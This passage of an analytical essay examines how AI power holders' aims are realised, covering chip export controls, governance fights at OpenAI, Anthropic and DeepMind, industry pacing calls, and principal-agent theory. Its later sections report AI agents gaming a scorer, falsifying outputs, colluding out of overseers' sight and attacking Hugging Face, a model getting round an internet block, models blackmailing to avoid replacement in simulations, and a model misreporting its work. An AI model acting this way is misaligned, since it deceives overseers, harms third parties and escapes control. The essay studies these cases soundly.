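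### Changes of policy in Washington

The US government has not applied the controls consistently. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, then approved them under licence three months later. Since January 2026 it has also considered applications to sell the more powerful H200, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. The Biden administration published another set of limits, on chip exports worldwide, in January 2025, but they never came into force.

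In November 2026 the US government tightened its export rules again, requiring a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury secretary had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a rupture with China during a trade truce, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) reports.

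Trump said he understood both sides. A government that wants a lead in AI, sales for its companies and good relations with China cannot fully pursue all three. The third condition, that holders keep their aims, is therefore hard to meet even within one administration.

### How much delay the controls bought

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power for training would give it a 13-month lead if nobody distilled American models. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half, to 6.5 months (reported in Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

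Not all of this lead comes from the controls, because American companies also spend far more. Heffernan cites projections that the largest American cloud companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, while their Chinese counterparts invest $102 billion. If Chinese companies could buy the same chips at the same prices, the difference in spending would still leave a gap of about 7.5-fold. A 16-fold gap is four doublings, so if all doublings count equally, each accounts for 13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.25 months of the 13-month lead. A 7.5-fold gap is about 2.9 doublings, or 9.4 months. On these assumptions, the controls add between three and four months, before accounting for distillation.

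This calculation is crude. Chinese companies may be spending less because they cannot buy the chips they want, in which case the controls have had more effect than it suggests. But it helps explain why a large difference in hardware need not produce a long lead. It also implies that halving China's computing power again would add only about three months. Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, is more optimistic and says that acting against both evasion and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

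Even a lead in the best AI models may not bring dominance. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that China is more focused on efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that factories running cheap open models generate data that China can use to improve its industrial AI, and that this improvement depends less and less on the most advanced chips. If so, American industry could fall behind even if controls keep American models ahead.

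### How far the two cases apply to AI

In both cases, the same state held the technology and faced a large, determined rival with excellent scientists. Controls on technology may work better against weaker countries. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s, and restrictions on nuclear materials are probably part of the reason.

The American atomic monopoly also looks more valuable when compared with a monopoly held by another state. The scientists who urged Roosevelt to act feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany never came close, but nobody could have known that in 1939. Preventing a German or Soviet monopoly could have been worth a great deal, even if the American one brought few concessions in Europe.

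AI is harder to keep exclusive than atomic weapons or advanced chips. The US government could store its bombs and show nobody how they worked, but AI companies earn money by letting people use their models, and every answer they sell can become training data for a competitor. Theft would also save a rival more work. After Fuchs handed over the bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to build mines, reactors and factories, while someone who copies a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it. Private companies own the leading American models, so the government has to regulate or bargain with them, including over military use.

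A lead in AI could still prove more valuable than a lead in atomic bombs. AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors, whereas a stockpile of bombs did not help American physicists design the next weapon. A few months' head start in AI could therefore grow into a much longer one, especially if the leading companies kept their best models private so that rivals could not distil them. This has not happened so far, as Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones since 2023, but for most of that period AI did much less of the research than it does now.

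## The record of AI companies

Private companies own the leading American AI models, so their directors, founders and chief executives hold most of the power to decide how the technology develops. Several sought that power because they feared what others would do with it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they worried about Google's lead in AI. Five years later, a group of employees who wanted more attention to safety left OpenAI to start Anthropic. The record is short and covers only a few companies, but it concerns power over AI itself.

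### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had complete formal authority over the company that built and sold ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making very advanced AI benefit everyone, and investors had no vote. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They wanted a chief executive they could oversee. One of the four, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

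Altman lost his job that day, so the order worked in the narrowest sense. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, then offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

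The first condition, that people carry out the holder's orders, failed. The board could choose who ran OpenAI but could not make anyone work there, and the staff could move to Microsoft, taking much of what made the company valuable. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority while the employees, with Microsoft behind them, had real authority. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal found that the directors had expected it to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Most of the directors then lost their seats, so three of the four conditions were not met in this one case.

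The same review concluded that the dispute did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work, so the episode is weaker evidence about disputes over safety than its fame suggests. More of the staff might support a board that tried to stop a dangerous model and could show them why. The departing directors also won concessions from Altman, who accepted the outside review and stayed off the board until the review ended in March 2024.

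### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

Altman and the new board wanted to raise far more money than a non-profit could easily attract. In December 2024 they proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business and turning it into a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Investors had reason to press for a change. SoftBank, for example, could halve its planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

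The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, could block OpenAI's restructuring plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27% of the shares.

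Altman and the board got most of what they wanted, including ordinary shares to sell and no cap on investors' returns. They gave up the plan to end the non-profit's control because outsiders with legal authority objected. It is less clear how much that control matters. When the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards, so the foundation would be supervising itself. The foundation's main power, to replace directors, also resembles the power that failed in 2023.

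Musk wanted OpenAI to remain the non-profit its founders had announced in 2015. He gave it tens of millions of dollars but left its board in 2018, after a struggle in which, according to OpenAI, he had demanded majority control. His past donations gave him no right to make decisions there, so in 2024 he sued Altman and OpenAI for abandoning the non-profit aim. He lost in May 2026, as Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* reports. He had stopped meeting the third condition, keeping one's position, when he left the board eight years earlier, and by the time of the verdict he was running a competing AI company.

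### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's founders sold their London laboratory to Google in 2014 and obtained promises that included an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their work. Google gained the right to decide almost everything else. The founders later sought a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected the proposal, ending years of talks.

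DeepMind was then losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and Google covered the losses. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left behind the computers, the money and most of the research. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group and put Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, in charge of the combined group. Hassabis failed to get independence from Google but gained more influence within it. Google's money also paid for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. The sale was a success for anyone who sold DeepMind to advance science, unless they had sold on condition that no corporation controlled the results.

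The promise about military use lasted about a decade. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it deleted the pledge. Hassabis co-wrote the explanation, citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead in developing it.

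Google's leaders had made the promise and withdrawn it themselves, so nobody had disobeyed them and no rival had replaced them. Either their aims had changed, or they had decided that the same aims now required something else. Dependence on government contracts or an honest reassessment after Russia invaded Ukraine could explain the change, but the public record doesn't show which did. The employees who protested in 2018 had won the decision they wanted from Google, but they had not stopped Maven, which grew as the Pentagon hired other contractors, among them Palantir.

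### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders designed its governance with such conflicts in mind. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to choose a growing share of the board. The Trust had narrower powers than OpenAI's old board. In December 2023 it chose one of the five directors, and a spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the Trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even when it chose three. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, thought a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen there.

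Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who may vote on what afterwards:

| Shares | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Class F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
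| Class A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders would win a general vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every public investor voted against them, but they have no votes in the election of the Trust's directors. To replace the chief executive, the Trust would have to elect directors willing to make the change, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* distinguishes from a power to dismiss the chief executive directly. The Trust could therefore replace the chief executive slowly, if its own directors did not side with the management they worked with.

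The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the whole filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated their board in 2023 without any formal power to overrule it. Having that power at Anthropic would probably make a conflict more orderly, but it would not make the Trust more likely to win.

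If fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special voting share and the employees' shares disappear, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board then divides into three groups that face election in different years, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes, so a hostile buyer would need to win at least two annual elections to replace most of it. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks its members are better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

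Until then the founders can expect to keep their position, but a share structure is less able to preserve their aims. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. This weakens one personal reason to put profit first, but shareholders are only one source of pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost twelve years of revenue at that rate. Revenue is growing fast and needs to, because suppliers expect payment whoever controls the votes. Pfeffer and Salancik would look for influence among those suppliers and among the employees, whose wealth now moves with the share price.

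The listing raised $81 billion. No known conflict has shown whether the Trust would use its powers against the founders or what would happen if it did.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A founder with secure control can still fail because another company does what the founder refused to do. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the right to release it but held it back for more safety testing, hoping to avoid setting off a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and a race began anyway. Everyone at Anthropic had carried out Amodei's decision, which probably cost the company billions of dollars. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei said the choice was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". The fourth condition failed because Anthropic did not control whether a race began.

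Amodei tried to influence rivals by example. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to hold back models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would eventually make such rules binding. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, so the first part of the plan largely worked. But the promises were voluntary, and the companies could rewrite them.

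Anthropic weakened its safety commitments in stages. It had originally committed to define the safeguards for its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released a model under third-level protections without having fully met that commitment. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced the commitment and that it had since defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that a developer that paused alone could leave the field to others with weaker protections.

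In 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

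An invented example shows why both companies might release a risky model even if their leaders sincerely prefer caution. Suppose each values the outcome at 10 if both hold back and at 6 if both release. A company that releases alone gets 12, and the other gets 4. Each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does, because 12 is more than 10 and 6 is more than 4. But if both release, each gets 6 instead of the 10 it would have got if both had held back. A promise to hold back as long as the rival does can secure the better outcome, but only if each company can see what the other is doing and respond in time. Training happens in private, so neither could see much.

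It is hard to say whether the leaders' aims changed or whether they had the same aims and responded to circumstances. Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 is consistent with its founders' original belief that careful developers should stay at the front. A promise to pause even if competitors did not was always in tension with that belief, and the company kept the promise only until it seemed likely to affect what the company did. Someone who joined or funded Anthropic because of the promise would have been relying on a commitment its leaders had the power to remove.

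### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked the whole AI industry to slow down. It gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

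Within hours, Altman agreed that companies needed to pace development and promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, though the investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives. Musk may also have had more than one motive, since Anthropic buys data-centre capacity from his company, as International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already petitioned the US government to help slow the automation of AI research, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

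By early December the AI industry had not obviously slowed, though one might expect it to if its most powerful people all wanted that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. In November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new top models, which Mowshowitz listed in a single week's newsletter. Several companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models, but it was voluntary. In late November Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had published figures on how its initial training had improved over time and had suggested that companies use such figures to measure the pace. That could make a future limit easier to check, but nobody had set one.

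The two companies again made similar requests on the same day, 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require testing, place evaluators in every leading company and limit how fast AI may improve itself. OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may outstrip people, but did not propose a threshold or a body to enforce it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account, compares Amodei's proposal with a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress in October. The draft would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. It would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the full text emerged, Anthropic said it would change the part about the states.

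The outcome closely matches what each chief executive had the authority to decide. Each could admit evaluators to their own company, and both Amodei and Altman promised to. None of them could set the pace for the industry, so the second and third steps remained proposals. Altman thought companies could begin without waiting for new laws or exemptions from competition law, while Amodei thought some kinds of coordination needed them. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, thinks even a national limit would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international deal.

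The episode is still evidence that one holder can influence another. Altman made his promise on evaluators the same day as Amodei, in nearly the same words. But OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so it might have made a similar promise anyway. Amodei says influence also spreads through hiring. Recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear, which could still push rivals in the right direction.

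### Pauses, delays and a scrapped model

Leaders of both companies also slowed their own work during 2026. In August OpenAI found early evidence that its new model, Astra, might be extremely capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models in training, which added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity covered. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime (quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*).

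In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks without help, but in internal tests it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead without permission. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Mint (*OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*) that the company had to balance keeping a model within a user's instructions against making it give up too easily. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, where it had often launched products. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that a few days earlier the company had also suspended training of its most capable models, after one of them got around a block on internet access.

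These orders were carried out, unlike the board's order in 2023. It probably helped that the chief executive and the safety staff wanted the same thing, that researchers had found the problems themselves, and that nobody had to choose between their leader and their livelihood. The pauses were also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, less than two months after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had released the original Astra even though safety testers told it they could not determine whether the model was safe.

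Anthropic's largest delay came earlier in the year, when it held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Amodei later estimated that this gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. At the end of November, the company announced that it had moved the start of initial training for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the decision did not follow any particular incident and that the delay will grow if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused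 the general release of some new models and will wait 14 days before using each newly trained model for research on its successors.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had also listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October filing, before presenting it as a safety measure in November. The objection about verification is fair, but the filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors would expose the company to lawsuits. How much the delay hurts Anthropic is harder to judge. Although index funds had to buy its shares on the day of the announcement, the 15.9% rise that day suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss.

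Six weeks is also short compared with how much the work has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a year brings as much progress as 24 months did before. If a six-week delay stopped all progress while it lasted, the remaining ten and a half months would bring as much as 21 months did. The real reduction is smaller, because a delay to initial training leaves most other research running. Leaders who want more time for safety have therefore given up perhaps an eighth of the year's progress at most.

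METR's visit resulted from decisions by Anthropic's leaders, and it gave outsiders a figure that the company might have preferred not to publish. But Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that both companies have admitted evaluators without giving them the full access they promised, largely because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Elsewhere he calls OpenAI's evaluators "somewhat embedded". Jensen and Meckling would call the promise bonding, in which an agent spends resources to prove good behaviour, but the promise proves less if the agent chooses what the inspector may see.

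### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments can overrule a company even if its founders control it completely. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military under a 2025 contract that ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Although Anthropic had the right to set the terms on which it sold its models, the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

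Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out where necessary. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also sanctioned the company as a danger to the government's supply chain, a measure normally aimed at foreign adversaries. Hegseth relied on two different laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

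Anthropic sued, and on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records. The company had kept its position and its stated aims, but it had lost a large customer and faced six months of uncertainty. The ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for refusing, but a court cannot make the Pentagon accept the company's terms. Refusing was a reasonable way for Anthropic to keep its own model out of certain uses. If it wanted to keep the military from using AI in those ways at all, the result depended on what OpenAI and other suppliers would agree to.

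The president did not get immediate obedience either. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the day after the order, and the press reported that the military was still using Claude inside Maven, which Palantir by then supplied. The military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. In June The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike, and said that a human makes the final decision in such cases. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

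Amodei's uncertainty matters whatever the investigation finds. A supplier whose model runs on a classified military network sees little of what users ask the model, so it cannot tell whether they respect the contract. The second condition, that the holder knows which orders to give, fails here because the supplier cannot correct uses it cannot observe. Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude or negotiate for reports on its use, but it could not supervise individual strikes. Google's employees had left Maven to other suppliers in 2018, and eight years later one of those suppliers was running a model from Anthropic, the company most closely associated with caution.

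### Which cases become known

News coverage can make leaders of AI companies seem to fail more often than they do. Newspapers cover a boardroom revolt for weeks but seldom report that a chief executive asked for another month of testing and got it. Suppose these leaders make 100 important decisions, and 80 turn out as intended. If the press reports 15 of the 20 failures and 8 of the 80 successes, about 65% of the reported decisions will be failures, compared with 20% of all decisions. The real proportions are unknown, but most of what a company does in a week happens because its managers asked for it, and lists of famous episodes leave that out.

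The public record also underrepresents failures, because companies have good reason to keep them private but announce their pauses and cancelled models, especially when regulators and investors are watching. The Australian government learned only in September 2026, from an email to a public mailbox, that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its websites in June. A safety team's defeat in a private meeting is even less likely to become public. Famous cases can therefore help explain what stops leaders from getting their way, but they cannot establish how often leaders succeed.

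The effect of replacing a company's leader is even harder to study, because nobody can see what OpenAI would have done under another chief executive. The closest comparison is between Anthropic, a founder-controlled company with a safety trust, and OpenAI, which had fought over its non-profit status. By late 2026 both had delayed training, admitted evaluators and called for laws, while continuing to release stronger models. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, in which case who runs Anthropic mattered a great deal. Or competition and the same alarming incidents may have led both to act this way, in which case other leaders would have made roughly the same choices.

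## Whether developers get the conduct they intend from AI systems

Even when the leaders of an AI company agree about what its systems should do, they have to get the systems to do it. OpenAI's board lost to its staff in 2023 because the staff could leave for Microsoft. An AI system cannot resign, so it might carry out orders more faithfully than any employee. But it might also pursue aims that its developer did not choose and does not notice. People argued for years about whether AI would tighten or loosen control over results before they had much evidence.

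### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described one of two ways people could gradually lose control as follows. Machine learning finds what works by trial and error, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, because a police force could suppress complaints. At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually that job would become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable.

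Christiano's other worry was that training might produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because good performance earns it more trust and more important work, so its score would not reveal its aim. Christiano did not know how often this would happen but thought it very plausible by default. One reason for hope was that training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right aims before they became sophisticated enough to fake them. If they did not, then as armies and bureaucracies became automated, leaders might give an order and find that nothing happened. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the leaders would still have formal authority but no real authority.

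The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this did not fit what economists know about delegation. Agents who know more than their principal can collect *agency rents*, which are payments beyond what the work costs them, like the extra 10 in the earlier bonus example. Hanson expected rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI made an activity ten times as valuable, the principal would lose ten times as much but also keep ten times as much. Christiano's scenario seemed to require losses to grow so fast that people ended up worse off than before.

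Hanson added that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest losses. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ministers. He thought that people who saw AI as radically different had to show why.

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered with examples of real child monarchs, such as Edward V of England, who lost his throne, and probably his life, to the uncle who was supposed to protect him. Armstrong argued that economists study agents whom courts and rivals can punish, so their findings do not apply to agents who can get away with betrayal. A reader objected that a list of deposed children proves little. To show that a wider gap in ability makes delegation more dangerous, Armstrong would have to show that advisers depose children more often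 than adults.

### What the economic models leave out

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the literature and consulted several economists. They also asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous rents, and he said it did not. He expected AI systems to collect ordinary rents and people to become richer, but people's share of influence to shrink. He compared this to China's rise, which he said makes Americans better off unless it leads to conflict.

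If people's wealth rises from 100 to 300 while AI systems accumulate 700, people are three times as rich, which fits Hanson's expectation, but they own only 30% of the total. Principal-agent models can help estimate how much the AI systems would accumulate, but not what they would do with it. Carlier and Davidson point out that if an employee buys a gun with their wages and shoots the employer, economists do not count the death as an agency rent.

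The models are also of little help with accidents, in which an AI system does something harmful that its developer never considered. Carlier and Davidson borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a machine asked to make the oceans less acidic finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Most models rule out such surprises by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a model of a principal who unknowingly rewards a disaster would be easy to write. Its conclusion would follow so directly from its assumptions that economists have had little reason to study it.

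Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They concluded that existing models provide little evidence for or against either scenario, though new models might help estimate AI systems' rents. Complex work that is hard to monitor should raise these rents, while competition should lower them because a developer can easily copy an AI system.

They worried less than Armstrong about enforcement. They reasoned that people would soon notice if they could not hold AI systems to their terms, and would stop using them. A reader doubted this, arguing that people might keep using systems they could not fully control as long as the benefits seemed to outweigh the losses, and that a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to stop it.

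Hanson was not persuaded, and replied in comments on the post that agents in ordinary working relationships often do things the principal did not foresee, so critics had to explain why AI would be different in kind or scale. He also said that any theory can be accused of depending on its assumptions, and that he had only made a claim about who had the burden of proof. This clarification is fair, but it limits what his argument can show. Researchers have hardly studied agents cleverer than their principals, so their work offers little reassurance about such agents.

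### Language models as agents

Early tests with real AI systems gave both sides some reason to be interested in the economics. Phelps and Ranson reported in 2023 that, in a simple online shopping task, agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the aims of the person they worked for. Those models are now old, and current ones do much longer and more varied work.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the framework to groups of language-model agents. A supervisor, which may be a model or a person, divides a job among other models. Each of these reads documents and gets results that the supervisor never sees. Nobody can reliably work out a model's aims from its parameters, and the reasoning it writes down may not be how it reached its answer. Checking everything might take the supervisor longer than doing the job.

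The main example is scheming, in which a system withholds or distorts information to advance an aim its principal does not share. Economists have terms for two forms of it. A system that secretly does something else while at work presents a *moral hazard*, like Holmstrom's repairman whose effort nobody can see. A system that behaves well in tests to win trust, then misuses that trust, presents a problem of *adverse selection*, like a seller who hides a used car's faults. Better monitoring helps against moral hazard, but a developer facing adverse selection needs tests that a badly intentioned system cannot pass by pretending.

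Rauba and colleagues make an argument and report no new experiment. Their evidence that models have conflicting aims comes largely from simulations, including one in which models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The comparison with employees is also imperfect, because developers shape a system's aims through training instead of paying it. Rauba and colleagues reply that training rewards have not prevented unwanted aims from emerging. Christiano's argument suggests one reason, since penalising the misconduct testers notice may favour misconduct they miss.

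### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to solve a separate task in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. But between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

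*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research found during a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the message board began with an agent that had concluded it could not solve its task legitimately. Within a few hours, more than 50 other agents were posting, and they quickly found a general way to cheat. They then mistakenly worried that the automatic scorer would disqualify them for this, and spent days trying to make their answers look honest. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

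OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill accurately, but the agents pursued a high score. Their behavior was closer to Christiano's worry about measurable goals, and to the English hospitals that altered their waiting lists, than to a plan to gain power. But in pursuing a score, the agents also gained access to another company's computers and a private way to communicate. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, suggested that the pursuit of a score may be the simpler explanation. A system that tries very hard to finish a task may find it useful to hide information or influence whoever is judging it.

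The agents' cooperation is harder to reconcile with the economists' models, many of which assume that agents do not collude. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for the others. Carlier and Davidson had hoped that competition between similar AI systems would limit what each could gain, but these agents mostly helped one another. Hanson himself had listed easy coordination between agents among the things that make delegation harder.

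Copies of one model may also fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 clerks independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of cheating each day. About one cheats per day, which a supervisor can handle. If 1,000 copies of an AI system have the same chance of cheating but all react to a situation in the same way, the average is still one a day, but they all cheat on one day in a thousand and none cheat on the rest. The July agents did not all act alike, but one internal model was responsible for most of the attack. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

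The attack lasted longer than the period the investigators studied. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators had agreed not to examine how far the breach went or how well the safeguards worked. They found deliberately falsified outputs in more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsified outputs they saw were easy-to-notice tests, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

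In a personal account, the investigator calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The attack is strong evidence that agents can organise on a large scale without their developer's permission. It is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary office work such as accounting, because OpenAI had asked these agents to practise hacking, and at least some of them had tasks they could not solve honestly.

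### Unintended actions by Claude

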